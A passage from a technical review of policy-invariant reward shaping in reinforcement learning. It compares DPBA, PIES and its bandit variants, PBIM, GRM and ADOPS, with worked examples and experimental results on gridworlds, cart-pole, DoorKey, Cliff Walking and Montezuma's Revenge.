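| α (for Q) | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
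| β (for Φ) | none | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The best β for the corrected agent was four times α with bad advice and half of α with good advice. A small β spreads the same total shift over more attempts, so Sarsa can remove much of each shift before the next one. A small β therefore makes sense when the shifts do harm. But these results are weak evidence, because each is the single best setting from a coarse search and others may have done almost as well.

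It also follows that reversing the sign of the advice should help. If Φ learned from +R† instead of −R†, the shifts to advised actions would be positive. The corrected agent would then prefer the actions its advisor liked, and this preference would fade as Φ settled. The correction works for any bounded potential, so this version should be as safe as the one that uses −R†. But it would give up the original aim of making the shaping reward match the advice, because F would approach −R†. Behboudian and colleagues do not report testing this version.

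### How much can four cells show?

The 2015 guarantee covered every task and every advisor, so even one small counterexample refutes it. The grid experiment also shows that DPBA's flaw affects actual training as well as the theory. It doesn't show how often advisors would cause this failure in practice, since its bad advisor opposed the task at every opportunity and gave rewards as large as the one for reaching the goal.

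The claim that corrected DPBA is safe is also universal, so four cells do very little to prove it. It depends on the corrected derivation and on the agent's estimates catching up with a potential that has settled. The estimates did catch up in the grid, which is a useful check, but that is the only setting where Behboudian and colleagues tried bad advice on the corrected agent.

The proof does not cover learning speed, so the evidence for the slowdown is experimental. The tuning makes that evidence more convincing in one respect, since Sarsa without advice learned faster even though it was tuned over only four learning rates and the corrected agent over sixteen combinations. However, Sarsa's best rate was the lowest tested, and the best β for uncorrected DPBA was the highest tested, so better values may lie outside the range.

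The lower limit on β matters too. With β = 0, Φ never leaves zero, the shaping reward is always zero, and corrected DPBA is exactly Sarsa without advice. If the search had allowed small enough values, the corrected agent could have matched the unadvised one simply by ignoring its advisor. The size of the slowdown therefore depends partly on the range that Behboudian and colleagues searched. In their later test on the 20 by 20 grid, the corrected agent's reported β was 0.01, a tenth of its α. (This value isn't among the candidates that they list for that test.)

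The derivation of Q̃ supports the slowdown more generally, since it holds in any task where values are stored in a table. But it only shows which way the value of an advised action shifts, and that shift doesn't always slow learning. Wiewiora points out that starting values matter a great deal when an agent has to find a goal. In the worst case, the time an agent needs grows exponentially with the number of states and actions if its values start too low, but only polynomially if they start high and the environment involves no chance.

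The corrected agent can get some of the benefit of high starting values by accident. Suppose an advisor gives 1 for every action. The value of each action the agent tries then falls below zero, while untried actions stay at zero, so the agent prefers actions it has not tried. This could help in a large maze with a distant goal, even though the advice contains no information. Advice that singles out the right actions discourages the agent from taking them, but the disturbance could still help an agent that might otherwise repeat one useless move for thousands of steps.

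Behboudian and colleagues also ran corrected DPBA with good advice on the 20 by 20 grid, on cart-pole and, in the journal version, on mountain car, where an underpowered car has to climb out of a valley. Again it did not speed up learning. In cart-pole and mountain car, neighbouring states share parameters, so updating one state-action pair also changes the potential of the next, which adds a further term to the equation for Q̃. The results on these two tasks suggest that the problem isn't confined to tabular learning. However, four tasks are a small sample, and none was chosen to give the corrected method its best chance. Behboudian and colleagues then developed PIES instead of repairing the shaping reward further. On the same four cells, PIES reached the optimal policy under the bad advisor and learned a little faster with the good one.

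## How does explicit shaping keep the optimal policy?

Behboudian and colleagues proposed policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES) in place of DPBA. The agent learns its task from the original reward, learns the value of the advice separately, and uses the advice only to choose actions. The weight on the advice falls to zero during training, after which the agent is an ordinary Sarsa learner.

### The algorithm

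A PIES agent keeps the same two tables as a DPBA agent, Q and Φ, and adds a weight, ξ. A constant C sets how many episodes the advice lasts.

1. Give Q and Φ any starting values, with zero for a finished episode, and set ξ to 1.
2. In state s, take a random action with probability ε. Otherwise take the action with the highest Q(s,a) − ξΦ(s,a).
3. Observe the reward r, the advisor reward R† and the next state s', and choose the next action a' by the same rule.
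4. If ξ is above zero, update the advice table: Φ(s,a) ← Φ(s,a) + β[−R†(s,a) + γΦ(s',a') − Φ(s,a)].
5. Update Q with the task's reward only: Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γQ(s',a') − Q(s,a)].
6. At the end of each episode, lower ξ by 1/C until it reaches zero.

With C = 50, the weight is 1 in the first episode, 0.98 in the second, 0.5 in the twenty-sixth and zero from the fifty-first on.

Φ is the negative of future advisor reward, so subtracting it raises the score of actions the advisor favors. Behboudian and colleagues kept the minus sign only to match DPBA. Their pseudocode instead learns Φ from +R† and adds it to Q, which is equivalent.

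Advice takes effect sooner in PIES than in DPBA. In the corridor example, where β was 0.5, the agent's first step right from A lowers Φ(A,right) to −0.5. The next time a PIES agent is in A, it adds almost 0.5 to the score of going right. The DPBA agent got no shaping reward in A until its fourth episode.

### Why the advice needs its own table

A short calculation shows how PIES is related to the unsafe method of adding R† directly to the reward. Suppose the two learning rates are equal and ξ stays fixed for a while. Write D for the score that the agent uses to choose its actions, Q − ξΦ. Subtracting ξ times the update in step 4 from the update in step 5 gives

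D(s,a) ← D(s,a) + α[r + ξR†(s,a) + γD(s',a') − D(s,a)]

This is the Sarsa update for an agent whose reward is R + ξR†. In the first episode ξ is 1, so a PIES agent with equal learning rates chooses actions exactly as if the programmer had added the advice to the reward, and it is just as vulnerable to rewarding cycles as the bicycle agent was.

The second table lets PIES remove the advice later. If the programmer instead adds R† to the reward, a single table absorbs both signals, and the agent can remove the advice only by unlearning it. A PIES agent that lowers ξ from 0.5 to 0.4 immediately chooses actions as if the advice had been weighted by 0.4 from the start. When ξ reaches zero, D equals Q, which has never contained any advisor reward.

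### What the convergence argument covers

The guarantee rests on a theorem that Singh, Jaakkola, Littman and Szepesvári proved in 2000: Sarsa reaches the optimal policy under certain standard conditions. Among these, the agent must try every action in every state infinitely often, yet become greedy in the limit. It can do both if exploration fades slowly enough. For example, an agent can explore with probability 1/n on its nth visit to a state. It still tries each action infinitely often, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound.

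PIES can meet these conditions whatever the advice. The agent explores at random with probability ε even while ξ is high, and once ξ is zero its greedy choice depends only on Q. The Q-values it learned under the advice then serve as starting values for Sarsa, and the theorem holds for any starting values. The argument doesn't require Φ to converge or one learning rate to outpace the other, so it avoids the two weakest parts of the theory behind DPBA.

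The theorem does not guarantee an optimal policy while ξ is above zero. In the finish-or-wait example, advice worth more than 0.1 was enough to keep the agent waiting. The advisor gives 1 for waiting, so a PIES agent whose tables have converged prefers to wait as long as ξ is above 0.1. With C = 50, ξ stays above 0.1 for about the first 45 episodes.

Those episodes also have to end, because ξ falls only between episodes. An agent that never explored and had no time limit could wait forever in the first episode, with ξ still at 1. Exploration or a time limit prevents this, and the experiments used both.

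The theorem also doesn't cover how long learning takes. While the advice is active, Sarsa estimates the values of the advised policy, and under bad advice these may be far from optimal when ξ reaches zero. The agent still needs enough exploration to correct them. If a programmer fades out ε on the same schedule as ξ, the agent may have little exploration left when it first acts on Q alone. The theorem also applies only to values stored in a table. In cart-pole and mountain car, where neighbouring states share parameters, the guarantee is that the advice eventually stops affecting the agent's choices, and the agent is then as reliable as Sarsa without advice.

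### Tests on four tasks

Behboudian and colleagues tested PIES on the two-by-two grid with both advisors. They then tested it with good advice on the 20 by 20 grid, on cart-pole and, in the journal version only, on mountain car. In mountain car, the car starts each episode at a random position between the hills. The agent loses 1 for every step, and the episode ends when the car reaches the top or after 10,000 steps. For every agent, they chose the settings that gave the best learning curve.

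| Task and advice | Runs | C tried | C chosen | α chosen | β chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 by 2 grid, bad | 50 | 5, 10, 20, 50 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 2 by 2 grid, good | 50 | 5, 10, 20, 50 | 50 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| 20 by 20 grid, good | 50 | 50, 100, 200, 300 | 100 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Cart-pole, good | 30 | 50, 100, 200, 300 | 200 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Mountain car, good | 20 | 200, 300, 400, 500 | 500 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

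In the small grid, good advice helped PIES only slightly, because Sarsa needs only a few episodes to learn the task without advice. The improvement was clearer in the three larger tasks, where PIES learned faster than both Sarsa and corrected DPBA. Behboudian and colleagues published these results as learning curves and did not quantify the gain.

The comparison somewhat favours PIES, because it has three settings to tune and Sarsa has one. In the 20 by 20 grid, the search covered 64 combinations for PIES and four learning rates for Sarsa. The β of 0.5 for cart-pole is also missing from the paper's list of values tried for that task. The learning curves for PIES leave out uncorrected DPBA, the method it was meant to replace, so they show that PIES makes use of good advice but not whether it does so as well as DPBA.

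The 20 by 20 grid was a harder test than it looks, because an agent may be able to collect advisor reward forever by pushing against the right-hand wall. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a reward of 1 at the goal, an agent with fully converged tables would favour pushing until ξ fell to about 0.01, which with C = 100 happens in the last of the hundred advised episodes. PIES nevertheless learned faster than Sarsa, so its agents can't have been stuck at the wall for long. They probably hadn't pushed against it often enough to learn how much reward they could collect there.

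### Choosing C without knowing the advisor

The main practical objection is that choosing C depends on knowing how good the advice is. In the small grid, the best C was 5 with the bad advisor and 50 with the good one, the two ends of the range. Behboudian and colleagues report in their 2020 preprint that they set C according to the quality of the advice. But someone who knew the advice was bad would not use it, and people want a guarantee because the advisor may be wrong without anyone knowing.

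In the journal version, PIES with the bad advisor still converged to the optimal policy soon after the advice ended, even with C = 50. With the good advisor, C made almost no difference. A badly chosen C didn't change the final policy in this grid, but the agent still spent up to 50 episodes influenced by bad advice. That may matter little in a four-cell simulation, but a robot could break something in that time.

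It is also hard to generalise from the finding that the choice of C made little difference when the advice was good, since an agent in four cells has little to gain from any advice. In mountain car, the best value was 500, the largest that Behboudian and colleagues tried, which suggests that a longer schedule can help and that keeping C small is not always best. They did not test bad advice on any of the larger tasks, where a long schedule would do the most harm. They describe the schedule as an open problem and suggest that the agent could learn ξ from the quality of the advice, perhaps separately for different parts of the state space.

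Forbes and colleagues object to the fading. They argue that PIES preserves the optimal policy only by removing the advice for part of training, so its user must trade the benefits of the advice against its drawbacks. They describe ξ as a coefficient on the shaping reward. PIES doesn't literally work that way, but the calculation with D shows that the two are closely related. Their own methods aim to keep the extra reward throughout training.

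This objection matters most when learning takes much longer than the advice lasts. If an agent needs 10,000 episodes to learn and C is 100, it goes without advice for 99% of them. The effect of a fixed potential also fades, since it acts like a set of starting values. But these values influence the agent in each state until it has some experience there, however late that is, whereas PIES removes its advice from every state after C episodes, including states the agent has never visited.

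### Earlier ways of biasing the choice of action

The main idea of PIES was about ten years old. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, worked with agents that people train by pressing one button for approval and another for disapproval. From these presses, a program learns a model, Ĥ(s,a), that predicts the trainer's feedback for each action. They compared eight ways of using a finished model to help a Sarsa agent learn from the task's own reward. One of them, which they later named action biasing, picks the action with the highest

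Q(s,a) + w × Ĥ(s,a)

and leaves the updates to Q alone. They multiplied the weight w by 0.98 after every episode, so it fell by half in about 34 episodes. They also required the influence of the model to recede over time or with repeated visits, in order to leave the set of optimal policies unchanged. Their weight never quite reaches zero, but this makes no difference in the limit. If the model's predictions are bounded, the bias eventually becomes smaller than any gap between the best action and the next best.

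A second paper gives evidence about which kind of influence works best. In *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, Knox and Stone (2012) tested four of the eight methods on mountain car, with models from two trainers, and on cart-pole, with a model from one. They counted a method as a full success if it beat both Sarsa alone and the human model alone, over the whole run and at its end. Only action biasing and control sharing met this standard in both tasks. In control sharing, the agent takes the model's preferred action with some probability and otherwise chooses for itself. Adding the model's prediction to the reward did worst, and made no significant difference in cart-pole even with the best weight they tried.

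Knox and Stone conclude that advice helps more when it affects the choice of action more directly, and less when it has more effect on the updates to Q. They argue that designers add rewards mainly to guide exploration, which a reward can do only indirectly, by distorting the values the agent is trying to learn. Their results came from a different laboratory and from real human feedback, which makes the speed-up with PIES easier to believe.

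PIES differs from action biasing mainly in what it learns from the advice. Ĥ predicts the feedback for a single action, while Φ adds up all the advisor reward that will follow. Knox and Stone chose to predict single actions because a person who approves of an action has usually considered where it leads. Behboudian and colleagues regard Φ as more general, and it handles some advice that Ĥ can't. If an advisor gives a reward only for entering a certain room, Φ can guide an agent that is ten steps away, whereas Ĥ gives no guidance until the agent reaches the door.

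But adding up future advice also creates the rewarding cycles. In the 20 by 20 grid, an accurate Ĥ would give a push against the right-hand wall and a step down a score of 1 each, so the choice between them would depend on Q. Φ can make the push worth up to 100. For advice about individual actions, the kind that motivated DPBA, the simpler model may well be safer.

Bianchi, Ribeiro and Costa proposed an even earlier method, heuristically accelerated Q-learning, in 2004. It adds a weighted heuristic to Q when the agent chooses an action, and the heuristic changes as Q does. Knox and Stone point out that action biasing selects actions in the same way, with Ĥ as the heuristic. According to Behboudian and colleagues, Bianchi and his co-authors showed that Q converges to the optimal values under certain assumptions, but did not discuss how the weight affects policy invariance.

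That omission matters because Q-learning can learn the right values while the agent behaves badly. Suppose Q has converged to 5 for going left and 6 for going right, and a fixed heuristic adds 2 to left. The agent will go left forever, even though right has the higher Q-value. For policy invariance, the bias has to become too small to change any choice.

### Letting the results decide when to follow the advice

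The 2012 paper by Knox and Stone replaces a fixed schedule in one version, where the trainer can step in at any time. The model's influence grows for states and actions that have recently received feedback and slowly declines when the trainer stops. This method doesn't check whether the feedback helps.

*Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (Satsangi and Behboudian, 2023) treats the decision whether to follow the advice as a bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly chooses between options, called arms, with unknown payouts. At the start of each episode, the agent picks one of two arms. With the Q arm, it follows the values it has learned from the task's reward. With the Φ arm, it follows the values it has learned from the advice. The payout, which guides later choices, is the episode's total task reward, scaled to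 lie between 0 and 1. This method does not use the earlier weighted sum or the constant C.

Standard bandit algorithms assume that each arm's average payout stays the same, but the Q arm improves as the agent learns. Advice that leads quickly to a mediocre result will look better at first, and an algorithm that favours the best average so far may never give the Q arm enough episodes to catch up. Satsangi and Behboudian propose three rules to deal with this.

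Lazy PIES chooses between the arms with equal probability until the average payout of the Φ arm falls below that of the Q arm, then drops the Φ arm permanently. They claim that the agent converges to the optimal policy because the Q arm always stays. They acknowledge that a run of bad luck can make the rule discard a good advisor.

Racing PIES also alternates at random, but it waits for stronger evidence. It assumes that an arm's expected payout never falls as the agent uses it more. An arm's past average is then a cautious estimate of its future, and subtracting a margin for chance gives a lower bound. For an upper bound, a small neural network fits a curve to the arm's past payouts and predicts its average over the remaining episodes. Satsangi and Behboudian restrict the network's weights to non-negative numbers so that the curve cannot slope down. They average the predictions made so far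 and add the margin

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

where n is the number of times the agent has used the arm and δ is the accepted chance of error. The agent drops the Φ arm when its upper bound falls below the lower bound of the Q arm. With δ = 0.05 and 50 uses of each arm, the margin is 0.19. The advice then has to look worse by about 0.38, on a scale from 0 to 1, before the agent gives it up.

UCB-PIES (UPIES), named after the upper confidence bound algorithm for bandits, uses the same predictions but doesn't drop either arm. In each episode, it adds a bonus to each arm's predicted average and picks the arm with the higher total. The bonus is larger for the arm it has used less. After 80 episodes with the Q arm and 20 with the Φ arm, the bonuses are 0.34 and 0.68. The agent therefore tries the advice again unless the Φ arm's predicted average is at least 0.34 below the Q arm's.

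Racing PIES and UPIES also assume that using one arm doesn't affect the payout of the other. This is hard to accept, because the agent updates Q in advised episodes too, and good advice is meant to make Q improve faster. Under this assumption, the best plan is to use the same arm in every episode, a result that Satsangi and Behboudian take from earlier work on bandits with rising payouts. That conflicts with the natural plan for useful but imperfect advice, which is to follow it first and drop it later, as PIES does. The formula for the margins also overstates their reliability, because it requires independent samples, while each prediction reuses most of the data used for the previous one. Satsangi and Behboudian describe their assumptions as strong and say that the treatment of uncertainty could be improved.

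They first tested UPIES on an artificial bandit with two arms. One arm's average payout stays at 0.5, and the other's starts at zero and rises by 0.01 per use up to a ceiling. With a ceiling of 0.95, an agent that uses only the rising arm earns about 13 points less than the constant arm would give over the first 50 tries, but over 1,000 tries it earns about 900 points rather than 500. A simple ε-greedy rule stayed with the constant arm. UPIES found the better arm for all four ceilings they tried, two above 0.5 and two below. When they let the fitted curve slope down, a few unlucky payouts could lead the agent to avoid the rising arm.

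The most informative test was on a 20 by 20 grid with a reward of 100 at the goal and a penalty of 0.1 per step. The advisor rewarded every move east, which led to a nearer exit worth only 5. Such advice is more realistic than advice that opposes the task at every step, because following it brings some success. The ε-greedy rule kept following the advisor to the smaller reward. UPIES found the optimal policy almost as quickly as an agent without advice, and racing PIES found it later. Satsangi and Behboudian don't report how lazy PIES did with this advisor. With good advice, all three rules sped up learning. With an advisor who rewarded only moves away from the goal, lazy PIES dropped the advice from the start, while the advice briefly misled the other two before they recovered.

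The last two tests used deep Q-networks, which are neural networks that estimate action values, and took advice from networks already trained on the same task. In cart-pole, all three rules beat learning without advice, and UPIES was the fastest. In the video game Pong, the agent played from the screen image. This test included only UPIES, to save computation, and UPIES needed fewer episodes than the agent without advice. The two tests extend explicit shaping beyond tables and tile coding, but only with helpful advisors.

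The experiments show that the agent can decide when to follow an advisor without being told how good the advice is. None of them includes PIES with a fixed schedule, so they don't show how much this improves on a reasonable guess at C. Each decision applies to a whole episode, so the agent can't follow an advisor in the half of a maze where the advice is right and ignore it in the half where it is wrong. Satsangi and Behboudian suggest making the choice separately for every state and action, at every step.

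## Can an arbitrary reward be made safe without fading it out?

PIES makes an extra reward safe by fading it out. Three later methods leave the reward in place throughout training and correct for its effect. Forbes and his colleagues at North Carolina State University designed all three for intrinsic motivation, meaning rewards that an agent generates for itself, usually for reaching unfamiliar situations.

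Such rewards can mislead an agent just as an advisor can. An agent that earns reward for seeing things it can't predict may stay in front of a screen of random images, which researchers call the noisy TV problem. Programmers often shrink the reward until the trouble stops, but a smaller reward also helps the agent less, and shrinking it guarantees nothing. DPBA doesn't solve the problem either, because its secondary value function can't converge while the reward keeps changing.

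In the formulas below, R†_t is the extra reward at step t, whether it comes from an advisor or the agent itself, and F_t is what the agent actually receives on top of the task's reward.

### Taking the reward back at the end of the episode

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, introduce a method called Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation (PBIM). It starts from an observation that makes DPBA's second table unnecessary. Let U_t be the discounted sum of extra reward from step t to the end of the episode. Then, by definition,

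R†_t = U_t − γU_{t+1}

If we set Φ_t = −U_t, then R†_t = γΦ_{t+1} − Φ_t, so any reward is already a difference of potentials. The potential is the negative of the extra reward still to come. DPBA learns to estimate this potential, but PBIM doesn't need its value, because the agent needs only the difference, which is R†_t itself.

This leaves the problem that defeated DPBA: the remainder, −Φ_t, depends on the agent's action. PBIM cancels it at the other end of the sum. The usual rule sets the potential to zero when an episode ends, but PBIM sets it to −U_0/γ^N, where N is the number of steps in the episode. From step t onwards, the shaping rewards then add up to

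U_t − U_0/γ^t = −(R†_0/γ^t + R†_1/γ^(t−1) + … + R†_{t−1}/γ)

The future rewards have dropped out. The rest depends only on rewards the agent has already received, which its current action can't change. The agent therefore has no potential to add back when it compares actions.

In practice, the agent receives R† as usual until the last step, where it receives

F_{N−1} = −(R†_0/γ^(N−1) + R†_1/γ^(N−2) + … + R†_{N−2}/γ)

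Take an episode of three steps with extra rewards of 1, 0 and 1, and γ = 0.9. On the last step the agent receives −1/0.81, or about −1.23, and the discounted total is 1 + 0 − 0.81 × 1.23 = 0. The last step's own reward of 1 does not appear, because the formula replaces it. A program that paid it would have to take it back on the same step. (The group's 2025 paper restates the formula with an exponent that is off by one. That version gives −1.37 and leaves a total of −0.11.)

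Suppose the agent had found something on the second step that earned an extra reward of 5 instead of 0. The extra reward on the last step would then be −6.79 instead of −1.23. Discounted to the second step, the extra reward totals 5 − 0.9 × 6.79 = −1.11 with the find and 0 − 0.9 × 1.23 = −1.11 without it, so the find gives the agent no reason to prefer one action over another. The last step subtracts all the earlier extra rewards, each multiplied by 1/γ for every step since the agent received it.

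The method works only if episodes end. In the earlier example of an agent that can finish or wait, an agent that waited forever would collect the advisor's reward without ever having it deducted. The method also requires that R†_t not depend on actions the agent takes after step t. An advisor who scores each action as it happens meets this condition, but a trainer who watches a whole episode and then rewards the early moves because the episode turned out well does not. Forbes and colleagues give empowerment, which values a state partly by what the agent could do from there, as an example of intrinsic motivation that fails this condition.

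The argument is that a reward that adds up to zero can still help an agent learn, because the agent discovers this late. Early in training, the reward draws the agent towards new places. By the time it learns that it will later lose what it gained, it may also have learned the task. The benefit therefore depends on which of the two it learns first.

PBIM may at first teach the agent to avoid the places where episodes end, including the goal, because rewards for novelty are almost always positive and the last step of nearly every episode therefore carries a large penalty. A normalised version subtracts the running average of the extra reward before applying the formula. With an average of 2/3, the rewards in the example become 0.33, −0.67 and 0.33, which still add up to zero after discounting but no longer end in a penalty.

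### What the learner has to keep track of

The proof compares actions given the episode's full history so far. Many agents don't keep that history, and a two-step example (not from the papers) shows why this matters. In the first state, the agent chooses between two actions that lead to the same second state. The first action gives an extra reward of 1, and the other gives none. The next step ends the episode. With γ = 0.9, that step gives an extra reward of −1.11 if the agent took the first action, and none otherwise. The discounted extra reward over the whole episode is therefore zero for both actions.

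Tabular Sarsa and Q-learning keep just one value for that last step. If the agent takes the reward half the time, this value settles at the average deduction, −0.56. The first action then scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the other scores 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. The gap is 1, the same as with no deduction, because the deduction lowers both scores equally. It stays at 1 however long the agent trains.

An agent avoids this if it learns from the returns of whole episodes, or if its state includes the outstanding balance. The program can easily maintain the balance by adding each new reward and dividing by γ. Otherwise, the agent can learn the wrong preference even when the theorem holds. DPBA had a related problem, in which Sarsa credited part of an action's effect to the previous action.

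### Spreading the repayment over the episode

In the longer 2024 paper, Forbes and colleagues generalise PBIM so that the agent can repay each reward at any later time, or in instalments. They call this Generalized Reward Matching (GRM). The designer chooses a matching function m_{t,i}, which gives the share of the reward from step i that the agent repays at step t. The agent receives

F_t = R†_t − Σ_{i=0}^{t} γ^(i−t) m_{t,i} R†_i

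The shares for each reward have to add up to 1 by the end of the episode, and the agent can't repay a reward before receiving it. GRM also keeps PBIM's two assumptions, that episodes end and that the extra rewards don't depend on future actions.

The table applies three matching functions to the same three-step episode.

| Step | Extra reward R† | Repay at the end (PBIM) | Repay one step later | Repay the first reward in two halves |
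|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −1.11 | −0.56 |
| 3 | 1 | −1.23 | 0 | −0.62 |
| Discounted total | 1.81 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The paper's experiments cancel each reward after a fixed delay of D steps, and cancel any that remain when the episode ends. A delay of zero cancels every reward immediately, so the agent gets no extra reward. A delay at least as long as the episode gives PBIM. Forbes and colleagues prove that GRM covers every potential-based shaping reward that meets their condition for safety, so a designer who uses GRM still has access to all the older methods of that kind. The proof doesn't show how to choose a matching function, and they leave that question to experiment.

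With a delay of one step, GRM is ordinary shaping with a potential over states if the extra reward depends only on the state the agent enters. The agent receives that state's reward on arrival and gives it back, divided by γ, on departure. A table of values is then enough, so the bookkeeping problem disappears. If the reward depends on the action, as advice usually does, the problem remains.

A short delay also weakens steady encouragement. If an advisor gives 1 on every step and γ is 0.9, the agent receives 1 on the first step and then 1 − 1.11 = −0.11 on each later step. The agent therefore receives a small penalty for continuing to follow the advice. A similar complaint about hand-made potentials led to DPBA.

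### Keys, doors and cliffs

Both 2024 papers test their methods in DoorKey, a small grid in which the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agent sees only part of the grid, receives a reward of 1 at the goal and has at most 640 steps. The extra reward is α/n, where n counts the agent's visits to its present position in that episode, with separate counts for when it is carrying the key. According to the papers' inequality, this reward makes waiting for one step worthwhile when α/(n+1) exceeds 1 − γ. In the harshest setting (α = 0.025, γ = 0.995), that is true up to the third visit to a position.

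The agents learned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts a neural network's policy gradually, and their networks had a memory of earlier steps. Each agent trained for 10 million steps in total. The table combines the results at γ = 0.995. "Steps" is the average episode length at the end of training, so lower is better.

| Extra reward | Millions of steps to converge, α = 0.02 | Steps, α = 0.02 | Millions of steps to converge, α = 0.025 | Steps, α = 0.025 |
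|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | never | 634.8 | never | 634.8 |
| Uncorrected | 2.88 | 60.5 | 6.07 | 62.0 |
| PBIM | never | 635.9 | never | 634.7 |
| PBIM, normalised | 1.67 | 51.8 | 1.26 | 51.2 |
| GRM, delay 1 | never | 634.5 | 5.86 | 35.7 |
| GRM, delay 1, normalised | 2.62 | 36.3 | 1.67 | 37.5 |
| GRM, delay 10 | 1.17 | 37.6 | 1.18 | 37.6 |
| GRM, delay 10, normalised | 1.50 | 37.1 | 1.19 | 38.0 |

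A delay of ten steps did best overall. It was several times faster than the uncorrected reward in the harshest setting, and its agents ended up taking about 38 steps instead of 62. Normalised PBIM was nearly as fast, but its agents still took about 51 steps at the end. A reward that leaves the optimal policy unchanged should let agents eventually reach the high thirties, so 10 million training steps were not enough for the guarantee to take full effect there. PBIM without normalisation did no better than no extra reward.

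In a milder setting (α = 0.005, γ = 0.99), the agent could learn without the extra reward, taking 2.95 million steps. The uncorrected reward cut this to 1.46 million steps, and normalised PBIM cut it to 1.67 million. Forbes and colleagues suggest that in an easy task the PBIM agent learns that the extra reward is worthless before it has finished learning from it. The corrected agent's final episodes were slightly shorter, though, at 36.4 steps against 37.3.

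The papers' significance tests appear to compare data points from the end of single training runs. They therefore show that the trained agents differed, but not how much the results would vary from one training run to another.

In Cliff Walking, an agent has to cross a grid along the edge of a cliff. It gains 100 at the goal, loses 100 if it falls and loses 1 for any other move. The best route takes 13 moves and earns 88. The agent learned by Q-learning with a table and didn't need an extra reward. The experimenters deliberately gave it an unhelpful one, random network distillation (RND), to see which corrections would keep it from being distracted. In RND, one neural network learns to predict the output of another whose weights are random and fixed. The prediction error is the reward, and it falls as a state becomes familiar.

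In the first paper, agents with uncorrected RND or plain PBIM did not reach the goal, while agents with normalised PBIM earned as much on average as those with no extra reward. The longer paper repeated the test with GRM, again averaging 10 runs. When exploration was switched off at the end, only the agents with no extra reward and those with a one-step delay consistently took the 13-move route. This fits the analysis above, because RND rewards the state the agent enters, so a one-step delay amounts to a potential over states. Normalised PBIM lacks this protection when a table-based agent learns one step at a time. It may have succeeded in the first paper more because subtracting the average removes the incentive to linger than because of the repayment.

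Results on a longer cliff, 50 cells wide, are hard to use because the two papers disagree. In the first paper, no agent learned a stable route, though normalised PBIM earned significantly more than no extra reward. In the second, with the same listed settings, the agent without an extra reward averaged about 48, and so did several of the corrected agents. The paper gives the maximum as 49. It doesn't explain why its results differ from the first paper's, and given those results, the experiment no longer provides evidence that PBIM helped.

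### Correcting only the rewards that would change a choice

PBIM and GRM make the extra reward from any point onwards independent of the agent's next action, which is sufficient for safety but stricter than necessary. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, give the simple counterexample of adding the task's own reward a second time. This doubles every value and changes no ranking, even though the extra return depends on what the agent does. GRM can't produce such a reward, and converting it with GRM would remove the useful information.

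Their method, Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (ADOPS), steps in only when the extra reward would tip a decision. It needs separate value estimates for the task's reward, marked E for extrinsic, and for the extra reward, marked I for intrinsic. V(s) is the value of a state under the agent's current policy. For each action, the method computes how far its combined value falls short of the state's:

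gap = V_E(s) + V_I(s) − Q_E(s,a) − R† − γV_I(s')

The agent then receives

F = R† + min(0, gap − ε) if Q_E(s,a) < V_E(s)

F = R† + max(0, gap) if Q_E(s,a) ≥ V_E(s)

where ε is a tiny positive number (10⁻⁷ in the experiments). If an action is worse than the current policy for the task, the rule cuts the extra reward until the action also looks worse overall. If the action is at least as good as the current policy, the rule raises the extra reward, where necessary, until it looks at least as good overall. Otherwise the agent receives R† unchanged.

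In the finish-or-wait example, γ is 0.9 and the advisor gives 1 for waiting. Suppose the agent currently finishes, so V_E is 1 and V_I is 0. Waiting once and then finishing is worth 0.9 to the task. Subtracting that 0.9 and the advisor's reward of 1 from the current value of 1 leaves a gap of −0.9, so the agent receives just under 0.1 for waiting instead of 1. Waiting then has a combined value just below 1, and the agent keeps finishing. The rule would have left a reward of 0.05 for waiting unchanged. If the advisor had rewarded finishing instead, the agent would have received her full reward every time throughout training, whereas PBIM and GRM would have cancelled it.

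Now suppose the agent's current policy is to wait forever, so V_E is 0 and V_I is 10. Because finishing is worth 1 to the task, more than the current policy's 0, the rule raises the extra reward for finishing from 0 to 9. Finishing and waiting then both have a combined value of 10, which gives the agent no reason to change.

The proof deals with such cases by assuming that the learning algorithm never settles on an "unstable" policy. In this example, if the agent finishes even occasionally, waiting is worth strictly less to the task than the agent's average behaviour. The assumption is reasonable for an agent that keeps exploring, but the guarantee depends on it. The rule also compares each action with the policy's average, not with the best action available, so for a while it may let the extra reward favour an action that is above average but not the best.

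In return, ADOPS drops both earlier assumptions. Episodes need not end, and the extra reward may depend on anything. But the proof uses the true values of the current policy, and a real agent has only estimates. Forbes and colleagues argue that the corrected agent still converges if the estimation errors are bounded and the underlying algorithm converges. Relying on estimates is a serious weakness for a method meant for exploration, because when rewards are rare, early estimates contain almost no information about the task. Until the agent earns a task reward, it estimates every action's task value as zero, and the rule raises the value of less novel actions to the average, which weakens the novelty signal the agent needs.

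A variant called ADOPES addresses this problem by multiplying the correction by a coefficient that rises from 0 to 1 during training, whereas PIES fades out the advice itself. The agent first learns from the raw extra reward, and the full correction applies only at the end.

### Montezuma's Revenge

The 2025 paper tests all these methods on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that is a standard test of exploration because points are so rare. The agents learned with PPO and received RND as the extra reward. Most methods got 20 runs, and each version of GRM got 10. Each version of PBIM got only one run because PBIM failed completely.

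An episode of the game can last 4,500 steps, and the discount factor for the extra reward was 0.99. By the end of such an episode, the reward PBIM must take back has grown by a factor of about 10¹⁹, and the experimenters observed rewards of that size. The agents almost immediately became certain of a single action, standing still, and never scored a point. Much smaller tasks can also produce very large penalties. In the finish-or-wait example with a limit of 100 steps, an agent that waited throughout would receive about −339,000 on the last step.

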